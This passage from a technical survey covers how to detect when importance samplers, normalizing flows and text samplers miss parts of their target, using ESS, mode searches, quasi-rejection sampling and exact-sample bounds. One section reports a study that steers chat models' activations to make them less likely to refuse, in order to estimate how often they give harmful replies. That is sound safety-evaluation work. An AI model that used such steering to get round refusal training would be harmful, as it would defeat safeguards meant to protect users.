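A real sampler won't match the restricted target exactly. Suppose that q(x) differs from σ(x)/ω by a factor of at most exp(δ) in either direction, everywhere in S. Each weight then lies between Zω·exp(−δ) and Zω·exp(δ). The squared mean weight is at least (Zω)²·exp(−2δ), and the mean squared weight is at most (Zω)²·exp(2δ). Dividing one by the other gives

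limiting ESS fraction ≥ exp(−4δ).

The factor ω has cancelled. With δ = 0.05, the ESS fraction is at least 0.82 whether the sampler misses 1% of the target or 99%. (The bound is conservative. The mean weight is exactly Zω here, so the same argument gives exp(−2δ), or 0.90.)

### Lost regions and wrong proportions

Missing a region altogether is one way to miss part of a target, and visiting it too rarely is another. Divide the target into regions with probabilities σⱼ, and let qⱼ be the probability that the sampler enters region j. The missing mass is the sum of all the shortfalls,

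M = Σ max(σⱼ − qⱼ, 0).

Xu splits this sum into the part from lost regions, where qⱼ = 0, and the part from wrong proportions, where the sampler visits a region but not often enough. If three regions have target probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the sampler enters them 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, the lost region contributes 20% and the wrong proportions contribute 10%. With enough draws, importance weights can correct the wrong proportions but not restore the lost region.

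If this sampler is accurate within each region, its weights are 0.625Z in the first region and 1.5Z in the second, and its ESS fraction is 0.84. If it also visited these two regions in the correct ratio of 5 to 3, all its weights would be 0.8Z and the ESS fraction would rise to 1, even though it would still miss the third region. The first ESS fraction is below 1 only because the sampler visits the first two regions in the wrong proportions.

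The mean weight has the opposite limitation. Averaged over the sampler's draws, it is

E_q[w] = Σ q(x)·Zσ(x)/q(x) = Z·σ(S) = Z·(1 − probability of the lost regions),

where the sum runs over the set S that the sampler can reach, and becomes an integral for continuous variables. It equals 0.8Z in both versions of the example. A user who knew Z could read off the lost 20% but would learn nothing about the proportions. If the sampler reaches every region, the mean weight is Z however badly it divides its visits, and a larger sample only estimates the same uninformative number more precisely.

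Xu confirmed this with samplers built to fail in known ways. They sampled exactly within each region but visited the regions in altered proportions, and some also dropped the lightest quarter of them. The table below covers the eight-Gaussian target and a target with 32 wells. The last column contains the estimate from Xu's check, described below.

| Sampler | Lost regions | Wrong proportions | ESS fraction | 1 − mean weight/Z | Xu's check |
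|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gaussians, two dropped, the rest in proportion | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 8 Gaussians, two dropped, the rest visited equally | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.937 | 0.104 | 0.165 |
| 32 wells, all visited equally | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.005 | 0.639 |

The ESS falls when a sampler gets the proportions wrong, but it doesn't measure how large the error is. Another sampler for the 32 wells favoured the heaviest wells too strongly. Its missing mass was 0.540, less than that of the sampler in the last row, but its ESS fraction was 0.013, about a tenth as high. The ESS falls far more when a sampler almost never visits a few regions than when it visits many regions somewhat too rarely.

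Comparing the mean weight with Z requires a reliable estimate of Z. Xu's reference value came from annealed SMC, which moves particles through a series of intermediate distributions towards the target. With this value, the missing mass came out as 0.058 and 0.064 for the two Gaussian samplers in the table, although the lost regions alone held 0.104. If the reference run underestimates Z, the gap between Z and the mean weight shrinks, so the typical error is to underestimate the missing mass. For text, exact samples from the target can bound Z from above and below.

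This distinction between what ESS and the mean weight detect assumes unlimited draws. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so formally it loses no regions and all of its missing mass comes from wrong proportions. But Xu acknowledges that with 40,000 draws, a region the sampler enters once in 100,000 draws looks empty. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a region as dropped when q is below some small fraction ε of the target probability throughout it. If q/σ equals ε throughout region B, the probability that N draws all miss B is about 1 − εN·σ(B), as long as εN is small. For family B, ε is 0.0002, so with 1,000 draws this probability is about 0.90, close to the exact 0.905. At that sample size, B behaves as a lost region, so comparing the mean weight with a known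 Z would usually reveal the missing mass, while the ESS usually would not.

### A search for the missing regions

Xu argues that detecting missing mass should take less work than correcting it, which requires retraining the sampler. Detection requires one point in each missed region and an estimate of that region's size. The proposed check has three steps.

1. Search. Start an optimiser from many scattered points and climb from each to a local peak of exp(−E), first with gradients and then with second derivatives. On a stretched target, gradients alone stopped at points some 18 units apart within the same region, many of them saddle points and not peaks.
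2. Weigh. Approximate each peak by a Gaussian of the same height and curvature. In d dimensions, its mass is exp(−E(x*))·(2π)^(d/2)/√det A, where x* is the peak and A is the matrix of second derivatives of E there. Dividing each mass by the total gives an estimate of σⱼ.
3. Compare. Draw from the sampler, assign each draw to the nearest peak, with distances scaled to the peak's own width, and add up the shortfalls.

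The check needs neither Z nor draws from the target. The Gaussian approximation is crude, but an error factor common to all peaks cancels in the division. If each peak's error factor is within a fraction η of a common value, the error in M is at most 2η/(1 − η). The 32 wells are far from Gaussian, but they have nearly the same shape, and the error there was 0.0014.

With 256 starting points, the check took 2.7% as long as training the sampler. Its average errors were 0.018 on the Gaussians, 0.0014 on the wells and 0.0008 on a rotated and stretched version of the wells. The best SMC reference took between 70% and 282% of the training time, with errors of 0.015, 0.008 and 0.111 on the same three targets. Xu also tried parallel tempering, which runs Markov chains at several temperatures and swaps their states. It estimates the region probabilities directly, without Z or curvature, and it reached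 the right answer but took 15.7 times as long as the check. The check's advantage shrinks in higher dimensions because second derivatives take longer to compute. At 128 dimensions, the check took 19% of the training time, and Xu extrapolates that it would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

The check also works when the sampler has no computable density and therefore no importance weights. Xu trained one such sampler on the 32 wells under two settings that differed only in how gradients are clipped inside the control term that steers the draws. With one setting, the sampler reached a single well and missed 57% of the target. With the other, it reached all 32 wells but in such poor proportions that it missed 56%. The check measured both missed fractions to within 0.006. The second result comes from two training runs, which is enough to show that this failure happens but not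 to estimate how common it is.

### What a search cannot establish

The search may also miss peaks. If one start reaches a given peak with probability α, then R independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − α)^R, which is about 37% when α = 1/R. Xu therefore compares the number and total mass of the peaks found by R starts with those found by a quarter as many, and checks how much of the mass lies in peaks reached only once. Of 60 trial configurations, 16 passed these tests, and 15 of the 16 had errors below 0.01. But a peak that every start misses doesn't affect any of these statistics. In one case, the full and quarter-size searches found the same four of the eight Gaussians, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

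An incomplete search can make the estimate of missing mass too low or too high. If the target has two equal regions and both the sampler and the search find only the first, the estimate is zero, but the true value is one half. In another of Xu's examples, the sampler visits a region that the search overlooks, one of three in the target. The check assigns those visits to the wrong region and estimates 0.37 when the true value is 0.2. Even with a complete search, random errors can keep the estimate above zero when no mass is missing, because the check counts only positive shortfalls and the errors don't cancel. For a perfect sampler of the eight Gaussians, the estimate was 0.098 with 256 starts and 0.006 with 1,024.

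Xu proves that no finite number of queries can certify coverage. For any algorithm that evaluates the energy and its first two derivatives at N points, to finite precision, one can add a Gaussian bump that holds nearly all of the new target's probability but is too far from those points to change any recorded value. The algorithm returns the same answer for both targets, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

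A simpler version for text can be inferred from Xu's proof, though the proof does not include it. After N reward evaluations, the reward of any unscored text can be raised without changing any diagnostic, because every scored text keeps its weight. If the unscored text has base probability 10⁻⁴⁰ and all other texts together contribute 1 to Z, raising its βr to 94 gives it 87% of the target. The earlier guarantee for bounded weights avoids this problem because it assumes a known limit on the reward.

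Xu tested the search on a more realistic landscape, a cluster of 13 atoms, and found no temperature at which several regions mattered and the search was reliable. The cluster has about 1,500 local energy minima, and the search found between 413 and 446 of them from 6,000 starts. At low temperature, one arrangement has nearly all the probability, and even a short search finds it. At higher temperatures, a search with 500 starts captured only 3% to 4% of the probability that the longer search had found. The regions with the most probability at those temperatures are broad and shallow, and optimisers don't reach them especially often.

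### Adapting the check to text

The search needs gradients and second derivatives, the weighing needs second derivatives, and the comparison uses the same second derivatives to measure distance. Text has no derivatives in this sense, and Xu explicitly excludes discrete samplers. The atomic cluster suggests another difficulty. A family of answers gets its probability from an enormous number of texts, each extremely improbable, so its highest-scoring text is a poor guide to its total probability.

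One could still keep the outline of the method but replace the scattered starting points with prompts for different kinds of answer, and the Gaussian approximation with importance sampling. This adaptation is an inference that Xu did not test. If q′ is the model with a prompt meant to elicit family B, one can average p0(x)·exp(β r(x))/q′(x) over its draws, counting draws outside B as zero. The expected value of this average is Z·σ(B) if q′ can produce every text in B.

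In the two-family example, suppose a prompt forbidding coordinates produces texts from B in the target's own proportions. Each text then has weight 0.5Z. A sample from the original proposal that contains only family A also has a mean weight of almost exactly 0.5Z, so the user would learn, without knowing Z, that B is as probable as A under the target.

A large estimate for an unvisited family would be good evidence that something is missing. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds ten times the true value at most 10% of the time. A small estimate would be much weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the prompted model may miss most of B. The method also can't find a family that nobody thought to write a prompt for.

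### Effective sample size from target draws

Physicists who study fields on a lattice sometimes have a direct remedy, because they can obtain draws from the target by other means. Since q(x)·w(x)² = Zσ(x)·w(x), the average of w² over the sampler's draws is Z times the average of w over target draws. The limiting ESS fraction is therefore

Z²/E_q[w²] = Z/E_σ[w].

Target draws can supply Z as well, because 1/w averages 1/Z over them. Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Flow-based sampling for multimodal distributions in lattice field theory*, combine the two facts into an estimate from N target draws,

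ESS/N ≈ N² / (Σ wᵢ · Σ 1/wᵢ).

When the draws come from the target, a region that the sampler neglects appears in proportion to its target probability, and its draws have very large weights. In the two-family example, the formula gives 0.0004, its exact limit, for ten target draws split evenly between the families. If only one of the ten comes from B, it still gives 0.001.

*Gradients should stay on Path* computed ESS from both the flow's own draws and target draws, for flows trained on a quantum particle that can sit in either of two wells. With eight time steps and standard reverse KL training, the average ESS fraction over five training runs was 0.99 from the flow's draws and 0.03 from target draws. With 64 time steps, five training methods averaged between 0.90 and 0.97 from the flow's draws, and all five averages rounded to 0.00 from target draws. Three of these methods minimised the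 forward KL, which should penalise missed regions heavily, but they estimated it by reweighting the flow's own draws, so a well that the flow never entered contributed nothing to the estimate.

Nicoli and colleagues compare two estimates of Z, one from the mean weight of the flow's draws and the other from the average of 1/w over the same target draws. If the flow has lost one of two equal wells, the first estimate is half the second. In their field theory, estimates from a flow trained with the reverse KL became biased once the target had two well-separated wells.

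Target draws are hard to get. Hackett and colleagues got theirs by adding a move to an ordinary Markov chain that flips the sign of every field value. They knew from the symmetry of the theory that this flip carries a configuration from one well to the other. No comparable operation turns a coordinate proof into a classical one with a known effect on its probability. As Nicoli and colleagues point out, someone who already has representative target draws can often use them directly and has little need of the sampler, although quantities that depend on Z are an exception.

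### What a high or low value is good for

Hackett and colleagues view a high ESS from a collapsed flow more favourably than Xu does. Such a flow fits the well it has found, so it is a useful component for a larger sampler. In the symmetric case, they drew from a one-well flow and flipped the sign of half the draws at random. The resulting sampler fitted both wells closely but put too little probability between them. If this approach carries over to text, a sampler that handles only coordinate proofs, but does so accurately, would be worth combining with one for classical proofs.

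The same interpretation explains why the ESS may fall as a sampler improves. In one training run on two moderately separated wells, the flow first settled in a single well. Its ESS dropped at around step 10,000, as the flow began to spread towards the other well. The flow reached both wells at around step 22,000. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by ESS alone could easily have kept one that covered only a single well.

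An ESS estimated from target draws can reveal that a sampler has missed a well, but a value near zero doesn't show that it has. Hackett and colleagues examined one flow that reached both wells. As they included draws of increasing weight from a sample of a million, its ESS fraction seemed to settle near 0.7, until two very heavy draws lowered it, the heaviest by a factor of about two. The estimate from target draws was close to zero. The configurations responsible for these low values lay between the wells and made up only about 0.05% of the target, so they hardly matter by the missing-mass measure. But their heavy weights make weighted averages from the flow unreliable, and Hackett and colleagues insist that the near-zero ESS correctly reflects this and is not a defect of the statistic.

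They also noticed that when the true ESS was low, estimates from different samples of the same flow disagreed widely. Checking for this disagreement requires no draws from the target. *Introduction to Normalizing Flows for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) warns that small batches bias the ESS upwards. Repeated samples reveal the problem only if some of them contain a rare draw with a large weight. For the one-component control, the ESS fraction was above 0.97 every time.

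### Reporting ESS with a coverage score

Feng, Lai and colleagues use the term "fake ESS" for a high ESS from a sampler that misses regions of the target in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (September 2026), and they pair ESS with a separate test of coverage. To build a reference set, they scatter points with random noise, move each one downhill in energy to a nearby minimum, and spread the points around the minima with a short random walk. They then centre a ball on each reference point that reaches to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the set. The coverage score is the fraction of these balls that contain at least one draw from the sampler.

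On a two-dimensional target with four wells, a flow trained with the forward KL found only two wells, so its coverage was 0.516, but its ESS fraction was 0.978. A second flow, whose training also used points from the search, had a coverage of 1.000 and almost the same ESS fraction, 0.979, so the ESS alone could not have distinguished the two flows.

On an 8 × 8 lattice field with two unequal wells, the ESS ranked the methods incorrectly. Feng and colleagues measured the weighted share of the smaller well, which a long parallel-tempering run estimated at 12.65%.

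| Training method | ESS fraction in three runs | Estimated share of the smaller well |
|---|---|---|
| No search points | 0.922, 0.907, 0.920 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| With search points | 0.853, 0.844, 0.842 | 13.2%, 12.9%, 13.1% |

The two scores complement each other much as ESS and the mean weight do. A lost region lowers the coverage score, and wrong proportions among the visited regions lower the ESS. The coverage score ignores proportions because one draw in a ball counts as much as a thousand. Feng and colleagues also state that the coverage score tests only for regions that their own search has found, a limitation it shares with Xu's check.

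For their higher-dimensional targets with many wells, they labelled each draw from the known positions of the wells instead of using the score, because nearest-neighbour distances become too similar there to separate one region from another. A version for text would probably need labels too, such as those from a classifier that recognises the type of proof, since texts are usually represented by vectors with hundreds of dimensions or more.

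## Error estimates computed from a text sampler's own draws

The searches used in physics to find regions a sampler has missed rely on derivatives or on distances between points, and neither is easy to apply to text. A convenient estimate of a text sampler's distance from its target would use only the draws the sampler already makes. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) introduced quasi-rejection sampling, an early text sampler that provides such an estimate.

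### Accepting draws up to a threshold

Quasi-rejection sampling relaxes rejection sampling. Let P(x) = p0(x)·exp(β r(x)) be the target before normalisation, and let w(x) = P(x)/q(x) be the importance weight. In rejection sampling, the user finds a number c that no weight exceeds, draws a text from q and accepts it with probability w(x)/c. The accepted texts are exact draws from the target. But the user rarely knows such a c, and may have to reject almost every draw if c is large enough to be safe. Quasi-rejection sampling works with any positive c.

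1. Draw a text x from the proposal and compute w(x).
2. Accept x with probability min(1, w(x)/c).
3. Repeat until there are enough accepted texts.

A text whose weight exceeds c always passes, but it still appears less often than it should. In effect the procedure caps every weight at c, and the accepted texts follow the distribution

σ_c(x) = min(P(x), c·q(x)) / Z_c,

where Z_c is the sum of the numerators over all texts. The acceptance rate is Z_c/c.

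The total variation distance between σ and σ_c is at most σ(w > c), the target probability of the texts whose weights exceed the threshold. This distance is the sum of the shortfalls, σ(x) − σ_c(x), over the texts that σ_c under-represents. Where w(x) ≤ c, the cap leaves the weight unchanged, and dividing by Z_c instead of the larger Z can only raise the probability. All the shortfalls therefore belong to texts with w(x) > c, and their sum can't exceed the target probability of those texts. Eikema (2026) adds in his doctoral thesis, *A Sampling-Based Exploration of Neural Text Generation Models*, that raising c never increases the distance, whether measured by total variation or KL divergence. However, raising c lowers the acceptance rate.

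In the two-family example, the proposal enters family B about once in 10,000 draws, although B holds half of the target. A sample of far fewer than 10,000 draws will probably contain nothing from B, so an error estimate computed from that sample can be far too small.

| Threshold c | Draws accepted | Share of B among accepted texts | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Z | 100% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
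| 500 Z | 0.11% | 9% | 0.41 |
| 2,500 Z | 0.03% | 33% | 0.17 |
| 5,000 Z | 0.02% | 50% | 0 |

### A word that GPT-2 rarely writes

Eikema and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with the constraint that the text must contain the word "Wikileaks". The reward factor is 1 for texts with the word and 0 for the rest, so Z is the probability that GPT-2 writes the word unprompted, about 0.00015. They compared three kinds of proposal and took a million draws from each one:

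- plain GPT-2, which amounts to discarding every text without the word;
- GPT-2 with one of five prompts, such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:";
- a version of GPT-2 that earlier work had fine-tuned to approximate this target.

With plain GPT-2, every weight is 0 or 1, so c = 1 is a valid bound and the accepted texts are exact draws from the target. The fine-tuned model gave the best trade-off among the faster options. The table uses figures from Eikema's thesis.

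| Proposal | Draws accepted | Draws per accepted text | Estimated total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, low threshold | 10% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned, medium threshold | 0.85% | 120 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuned, high threshold | 0.082% | 1,200 | 0.01 |
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.015% | 6,700 | 0 (exact) |

Some of the prompts raised the number of accepted draws to ten times that of plain GPT-2, at an estimated distance of 0.3, without any training. These results concern a small 2019 model and a one-word constraint. A current model with a learned reward could have a very different trade-off, and its weights would usually not be bounded by 1.

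### What the distance estimate leaves out

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2022), in *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, the journal version, present the distance estimates as a crucial advantage over Markov chain methods, for which such estimates are often impossible. The estimates are available because σ_c has an explicit formula. Computing them still requires an average over texts, and that average comes from the proposal's own draws:

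distance ≈ (1/2N) · Σ | wᵢ/Ẑ − min(wᵢ, c)/Ẑ_c |.

Here Ẑ is the mean of the N sampled weights and Ẑ_c is their mean after capping at c. The estimates of KL divergence and of the bound σ(w > c) have the same structure.

A region with no draws contributes no term to this sum. Its absence also lowers Ẑ, and dividing by the smaller Ẑ scales up the visited regions until they seem to make up the whole target. The formula then estimates the distance between the target and the sampler only within the visited regions. When 1,000 draws from the two-family proposal all land in A, every weight is equal, and the estimated distance is zero at every threshold. The user would see no reason to choose a high threshold, even though the true distance is 0.50 at the lowest threshold in the first table.

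The estimate is also zero whenever c is at least as large as the largest sampled weight, because the cap then changes no sampled weight and the two terms in each difference are equal. Every curve of estimated distance against acceptance rate must therefore end at zero, for any target and any proposal. The curve reaches zero when the estimated acceptance rate equals the mean sampled weight divided by the largest one. This ratio is the ∞-ESS fraction, so the point where the curve reaches zero gives no information beyond that diagnostic.

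The acceptance rate is much easier to estimate. It is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so with a million draws its standard error can't exceed 0.0005, whatever the proposal has missed. The error in Ẑ has no comparable limit, because the uncapped weights may have no known bound. A user can estimate the variance of Ẑ from the same draws, but Eikema acknowledges that this estimate may also be wrong, and calls the problem an "estimation circularity". The only solution he knows of is a known bound on the weights. The standard deviations in his tables come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the same million draws and so cannot add any text missing from them.

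Eikema and colleagues also generated 50,000 texts with the sampler and found that the frequencies of the constrained features closely matched the predictions from the weights. This confirms the formulas and the code, but the texts and the predictions came from the same proposal, so both would miss a region that the proposal almost never enters. In another check, they used two Poisson distributions with means 10 and 11, for which the exact distance can be computed, and found almost no bias with as few as 100 draws. These distributions overlap heavily, with a limiting ESS fraction of 0.90, so the test provides little evidence about proposals that miss part of the target.

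A footnote in the 2021 paper covers proposals that give some target texts zero probability. The true bound on the distance still holds, but its limit as c grows is 1 − σ(S) instead of zero, where S is the set of texts the proposal can produce. The estimated bound still falls to zero, because texts outside S never appear among the draws.

One of their own experiments had this problem. They generated paraphrases by translating an English sentence into German and back, and restricted the second translation to the 30 most likely tokens at each step. The proposal therefore gives zero probability to any paraphrase that needs a less likely token. Eikema notes the problem and its effect on convergence, but still calls the approximation excellent for two of the three test sentences, where the estimated distance was nearly zero. The true distance is at least the target probability of the excluded paraphrases,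 which the experiment does not estimate.

### Agreement between proposals

Comparing estimates of Z from different proposals partly avoids the circularity, because a proposal confined to part of the target estimates Z times the probability of that part. For the "Wikileaks" constraint, Eikema obtained 0.00014 from the fine-tuned model and 0.00015 from plain GPT-2. The second figure is an especially useful reference because plain GPT-2 produces texts containing the word in exactly the target's proportions, so it doesn't favour one kind of target text over another.

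How much the agreement shows depends on the error in the reference estimate. Eikema gives this error as ±2.5 × 10⁻⁷, but that is an upper bound on the variance. The corresponding bound on the standard deviation is 0.0005, more than three times the estimate. A million draws at this rate contain about 150 texts with the word, so a better figure for the standard error is about 8%. The fine-tuned model could then be missing up to about a fifth of the target without the estimates clearly disagreeing. The agreement rules out the loss of half the target, but this is a much weaker guarantee than the estimated distance of 0.01 suggests. GPT-2 writes the word "amazing" more often, and both proposals gave 0.0025 for texts containing it. That reference is based on about 2,500 texts, so the agreement limits the missing part to roughly 5%.

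If neither proposal is known to cover the target, agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence that they are correct. Both may undersample the same region, which is quite likely if they are the same model with different prompts. They may also agree while covering different regions. In the two-family example, a sampler confined to A and another confined to B would each miss half of the target and estimate Z at half its true value. Reading a few texts from each would reveal the problem.

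Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two estimates of Z differ by much more than their apparent errors, the lower one is more suspect, because large overestimates of Z are rare. Here the user has already sampled from several prompts, so the comparison needs no new draws.

One can compare the frequency of a chosen feature instead of Z. Sorting texts into categories can't increase the total variation distance between two distributions, so the distance between the category frequencies is a lower bound on the full distance. Eikema applied this to a Markov chain sampler that edits one token at a time, with the "amazing" constraint. Its texts had a lower average perplexity under GPT-2 than those from quasi-rejection sampling (58.7 against 62.8), which normally indicates more fluent text. He looked through one set of its outputs for defects, then sorted the other nine sets by whether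 a text contained a line break. The frequencies gave a lower bound of 0.28 on the sampler's distance from the target. A second Markov chain sampler, which drew whole texts from the fine-tuned model, had a lower bound of only 0.01 on the same test. This doesn't establish that it was close to the target, since it may differ in features that nobody compared.

### A check against direct sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an outside check for a similar calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimated the probability that a chat model gives a harmful reply to a particular query. This probability is Z when the constraint is harmfulness, just as the probability of writing "Wikileaks" was Z for GPT-2. The proposal is the same model with activation steering, which changes its internal activations while it runs to make it less likely to refuse.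 Importance weights correct for the steering.

They applied the method to 313 harmful queries and five safety-trained models with one to about fourteen billion parameters. For each query, they compared an estimate from 1,000 steered draws with the frequency of harmful replies among 10,000 direct samples from the original model. A separate classifier judged the replies. Most of the estimates were close to the direct frequencies, across probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. Importance sampling also converged faster per draw than direct sampling, and with 500 draws they found harmful replies to more queries than with 1,000 direct samples.

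Agreement with direct samples is stronger evidence than agreement between two steered models would be, because direct samples contain every kind of harmful reply in its true proportion. If the steered model missed most kinds, its estimates would fall well below the direct frequencies. A smaller omission would be harder to notice. Missing half of the harmful probability halves the estimate, which moves a point by only 5% of the axis on a logarithmic plot covering six orders of magnitude. The comparison therefore supports using the estimates to gauge the scale of a risk, but it doesn't show that the steered model produces all the main kinds of harmful reply.

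The check also weakens as harmful replies become rarer. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A single harmful reply gives an interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, whose upper end is more than 200 times the lower. Angell and colleagues caution that the direct frequencies are less reliable for queries that rarely produce harmful replies, and they exclude from the comparison every query whose direct samples contained none. Llama-3.2-1B gave at least one harmful reply to 99.5% of the queries, so few of its queries are left out. Olmo-3-7B did so for only 17.9%, so most of its queries are left out.

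Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison near its lower end. If the true probability of a harmful reply to a query is 0.00002, 10,000 direct samples have an 18% chance of containing at least one. The query enters the comparison only if they do, and its direct frequency is then at least 0.0001. An accurate importance-sampling estimate would therefore look at least five times too low.

Some of the published estimates are far beyond this range. The lowest non-zero estimate, for the model Phi-4 and one query, is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, direct sampling would produce about one harmful reply per 200 billion on average. Finding none in 10,000 direct samples would show only that the probability is probably below 0.0003. This check could expose a gross overestimate, but it couldn't distinguish 5 × 10⁻¹² from 10⁻⁵. The estimate is more credible as a rough lower limit, since the chance of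 overestimating the true value tenfold or more is at most 10%. It could be much too low if the original model's rare harmful replies differ from those that the steered model tends to write. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is exactly zero for the same query and 0.14 for a paraphrase of it. A zero means that no harmful reply turned up among the draws, so it sets no lower limit.

Angell and colleagues protect against missing replies by mixing the original model's token probabilities into the steered model's. With a mixing share α, the ratio of a token's original probability to its mixed probability is at most 1/α, so the proposal can in principle produce everything that the original model can. But the ratios multiply along the text. With α = 0.1, the bound on the weight reaches ten billion after ten mixed tokens. The defensive mixture, which chooses between the two models only once per text, would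 keep the bound at 10.

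## Bounds that use exact samples from the target

Angell and colleagues could check their steered sampler against direct samples because the harmful replies among those samples are exact draws from the target. Zhao and colleagues show that exact draws also allow a more precise check. With exact draws, one can bound log Z from above and below, and measure the KL divergence between a text sampler and its target in both directions.

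### Twist functions and the proposals they induce

The samplers that Zhao and colleagues evaluate rely on twist functions, which score partial texts. The optimal twist of a partial text s is the average reward factor over the base model's completions of s:

ψ*(s) = average of exp(β r(x)) over base-model texts x that begin with s.

In the introductory example, where the reward factor averages 1 after token A and 9 after token B, those averages are the optimal twists of the two openings. A twist function also induces a proposal, which multiplies each next-token probability by the twist of the extended text and rescales:

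q(token | s) ∝ p0(token | s) · ψ(s followed by token).

The optimal twists make the two openings equally likely, as they are under the target, and repeating the step for every token gives an exact sample from σ. Evaluating ψ* exactly takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues train neural networks to approximate it. Their own method, contrastive twist learning, minimises the forward KL at every text length. They chose this direction hoping to keep early errors from making the sampler discard openings with good completions.

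### Deriving the two bounds

The derivation is easiest for plain importance sampling. Let Ẑ be the mean weight of N draws from q. Ẑ equals Z on average and the logarithm is concave, so log Ẑ is at most log Z on average, which gives the lower bound.

For the upper bound, choose one of the N positions at random, put an exact target sample there, and fill the other positions with draws from q. Call this a planted run, as opposed to an ordinary one. The probability that a planted run produces the texts x₁, …, x_N is

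(1/N) · Σⱼ σ(xⱼ) · Π_{i≠j} q(xᵢ) = Π q(xᵢ) · (1/N) · Σⱼ σ(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ) = Π q(xᵢ) · Ẑ/Z,

because σ(x)/q(x) is w(x)/Z. A planted run therefore produces any given list of texts Ẑ/Z times as often as an ordinary run does. If P and P⁺ are the distributions of ordinary and planted runs, it follows that

KL(P‖P⁺) = log Z − (average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs),

KL(P⁺‖P) = (average of log Ẑ over planted runs) − log Z.

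Neither divergence can be negative, so log Z lies between the two averages.

The same divergences limit how far the distribution of the sampler's output is from σ. Suppose the user returns one text from each run, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and let q_N be the distribution of that text over ordinary runs. In a planted run, given the whole list, the probability that a particular text is the exact sample is also proportional to its weight, so the same selection rule applied to planted runs returns an exact draw from σ. Applying one rule to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so KL(q_N‖σ) is at most the error in the lower bound and KL(σ‖q_N) is at most the error in the upper bound. Their sum, the symmetrised KL, is at most the gap between the bounds.

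The gap also limits the missing mass. At least one of the two divergences is no more than half the gap, so by Pinsker's inequality the missing mass is at most half the square root of the gap. If the gap is 0.04 nats, the sampler misses at most 10% of the target.

In SMC, Ẑ becomes the product over all steps of the particles' average weight factor. At each resampling, the algorithm puts the beginning of the exact sample in a randomly chosen position, so that it is never lost, and fills the other N − 1 positions by resampling as usual, which may add further copies. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ratio of planted to ordinary probabilities is again Ẑ/Z, so both bounds still hold.

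Forcing an exact sample to survive can expose a bad twist function. Suppose the learned twists score the openings of classical proofs a thousand times too low. Ordinary runs will usually discard these openings early, and the surviving particles may have almost equal weights. In a planted run whose exact sample is a classical proof, the proof survives to the final token, where the true reward factor replaces the twist. The proof's weight then rises a thousandfold, which moves the upper bound away from the lower bound.

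### What the exact sample adds

In the two-family example, family B holds half of the target, but nine in ten ordinary runs of 1,000 draws miss it and estimate Z at half its true value. The average of log Ẑ over all ordinary runs is 0.46 nats below log Z. In a planted run, the exact sample comes from B half the time, and when it does, it raises the mean weight to at least 5.5 Z. The average of log Ẑ over planted runs is 0.65 nats above log Z, so the gap between the two averages is 1.11 nats.

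The bounds are fairly tight here. An ordinary run returns a text from B with probability 8.7%, which gives a reverse KL of 0.40 nats and a forward KL of 0.57 nats. The corresponding bounds are 0.46 and 0.65 nats.

Weight statistics are computed from texts drawn from q, and in most runs none of those texts come from B. Exact samples are drawn from the target, so each has an even chance of coming from B, however rarely q produces texts there. Physicists working on lattice fields rely on the same fact when they compute ESS from target draws.

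A single exact sample is enough for an upper bound, as Zhao and colleagues emphasise, but the bound holds on average over exact samples, and any one of them may come from a region that the sampler already covers. In the example, a single planted run gives 0.5 Z, the same as a typical ordinary run, about 45% of the time, and the gap then appears to be zero. Z/Ẑ averages at most 1 over planted runs, so a single run does guarantee, with 95% confidence, that Z is below 20 times the planted estimate. This guarantee is too loose to reveal the loss of half the target, which changes Z by only a factor of two.

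Smaller regions are even harder to detect. Suppose region C holds 1% of the target, and the proposal enters it once in 100 million draws but is accurate elsewhere. With 1,000 draws per run, an exact sample from C would raise Ẑ to about 1,000 times Z, which would be obvious. But twenty exact samples have an 82% chance of including none from C, and the two bounds would then almost certainly coincide. Even the true gap is only about 0.07 nats.

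The number of exact samples does give a direct guarantee about regions the samples miss. If a region is chosen in advance and none of n independent target draws fall in it, then by the rule of three its target probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 2,000 draws, that limit is 0.15%. Proposal draws would also require a bound on the weights.

### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples from the target whenever the reward factor has a known maximum. For a hard constraint or a classifier's probability, the maximum can be taken as 1, and each exact sample takes 1/Z draws on average. Zhao and colleagues collected 2,000 exact samples for each of two tasks, which took several hours for toxic stories and less than an hour for one-star reviews.

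Some targets provide exact samples with almost no extra computation. In infilling, the user supplies a continuation, and the sampler must write a beginning that leads into it. Zhao and colleagues sampled 25 tokens from the base model, treated the last ten as the given continuation, and kept the first 15 as an exact sample of the beginning. This works because sampling a beginning and then its continuation gives the same joint distribution as sampling a continuation and then a beginning from the target for that continuation. Grosse and colleagues introduced this method in 2015 as part of bidirectional Monte Carlo. It yields only one exact sample per continuation, and the user can't choose the continuation. The results are therefore averages over text that the model tends to write, and the sampler could do much worse on an unusual continuation supplied by a user.

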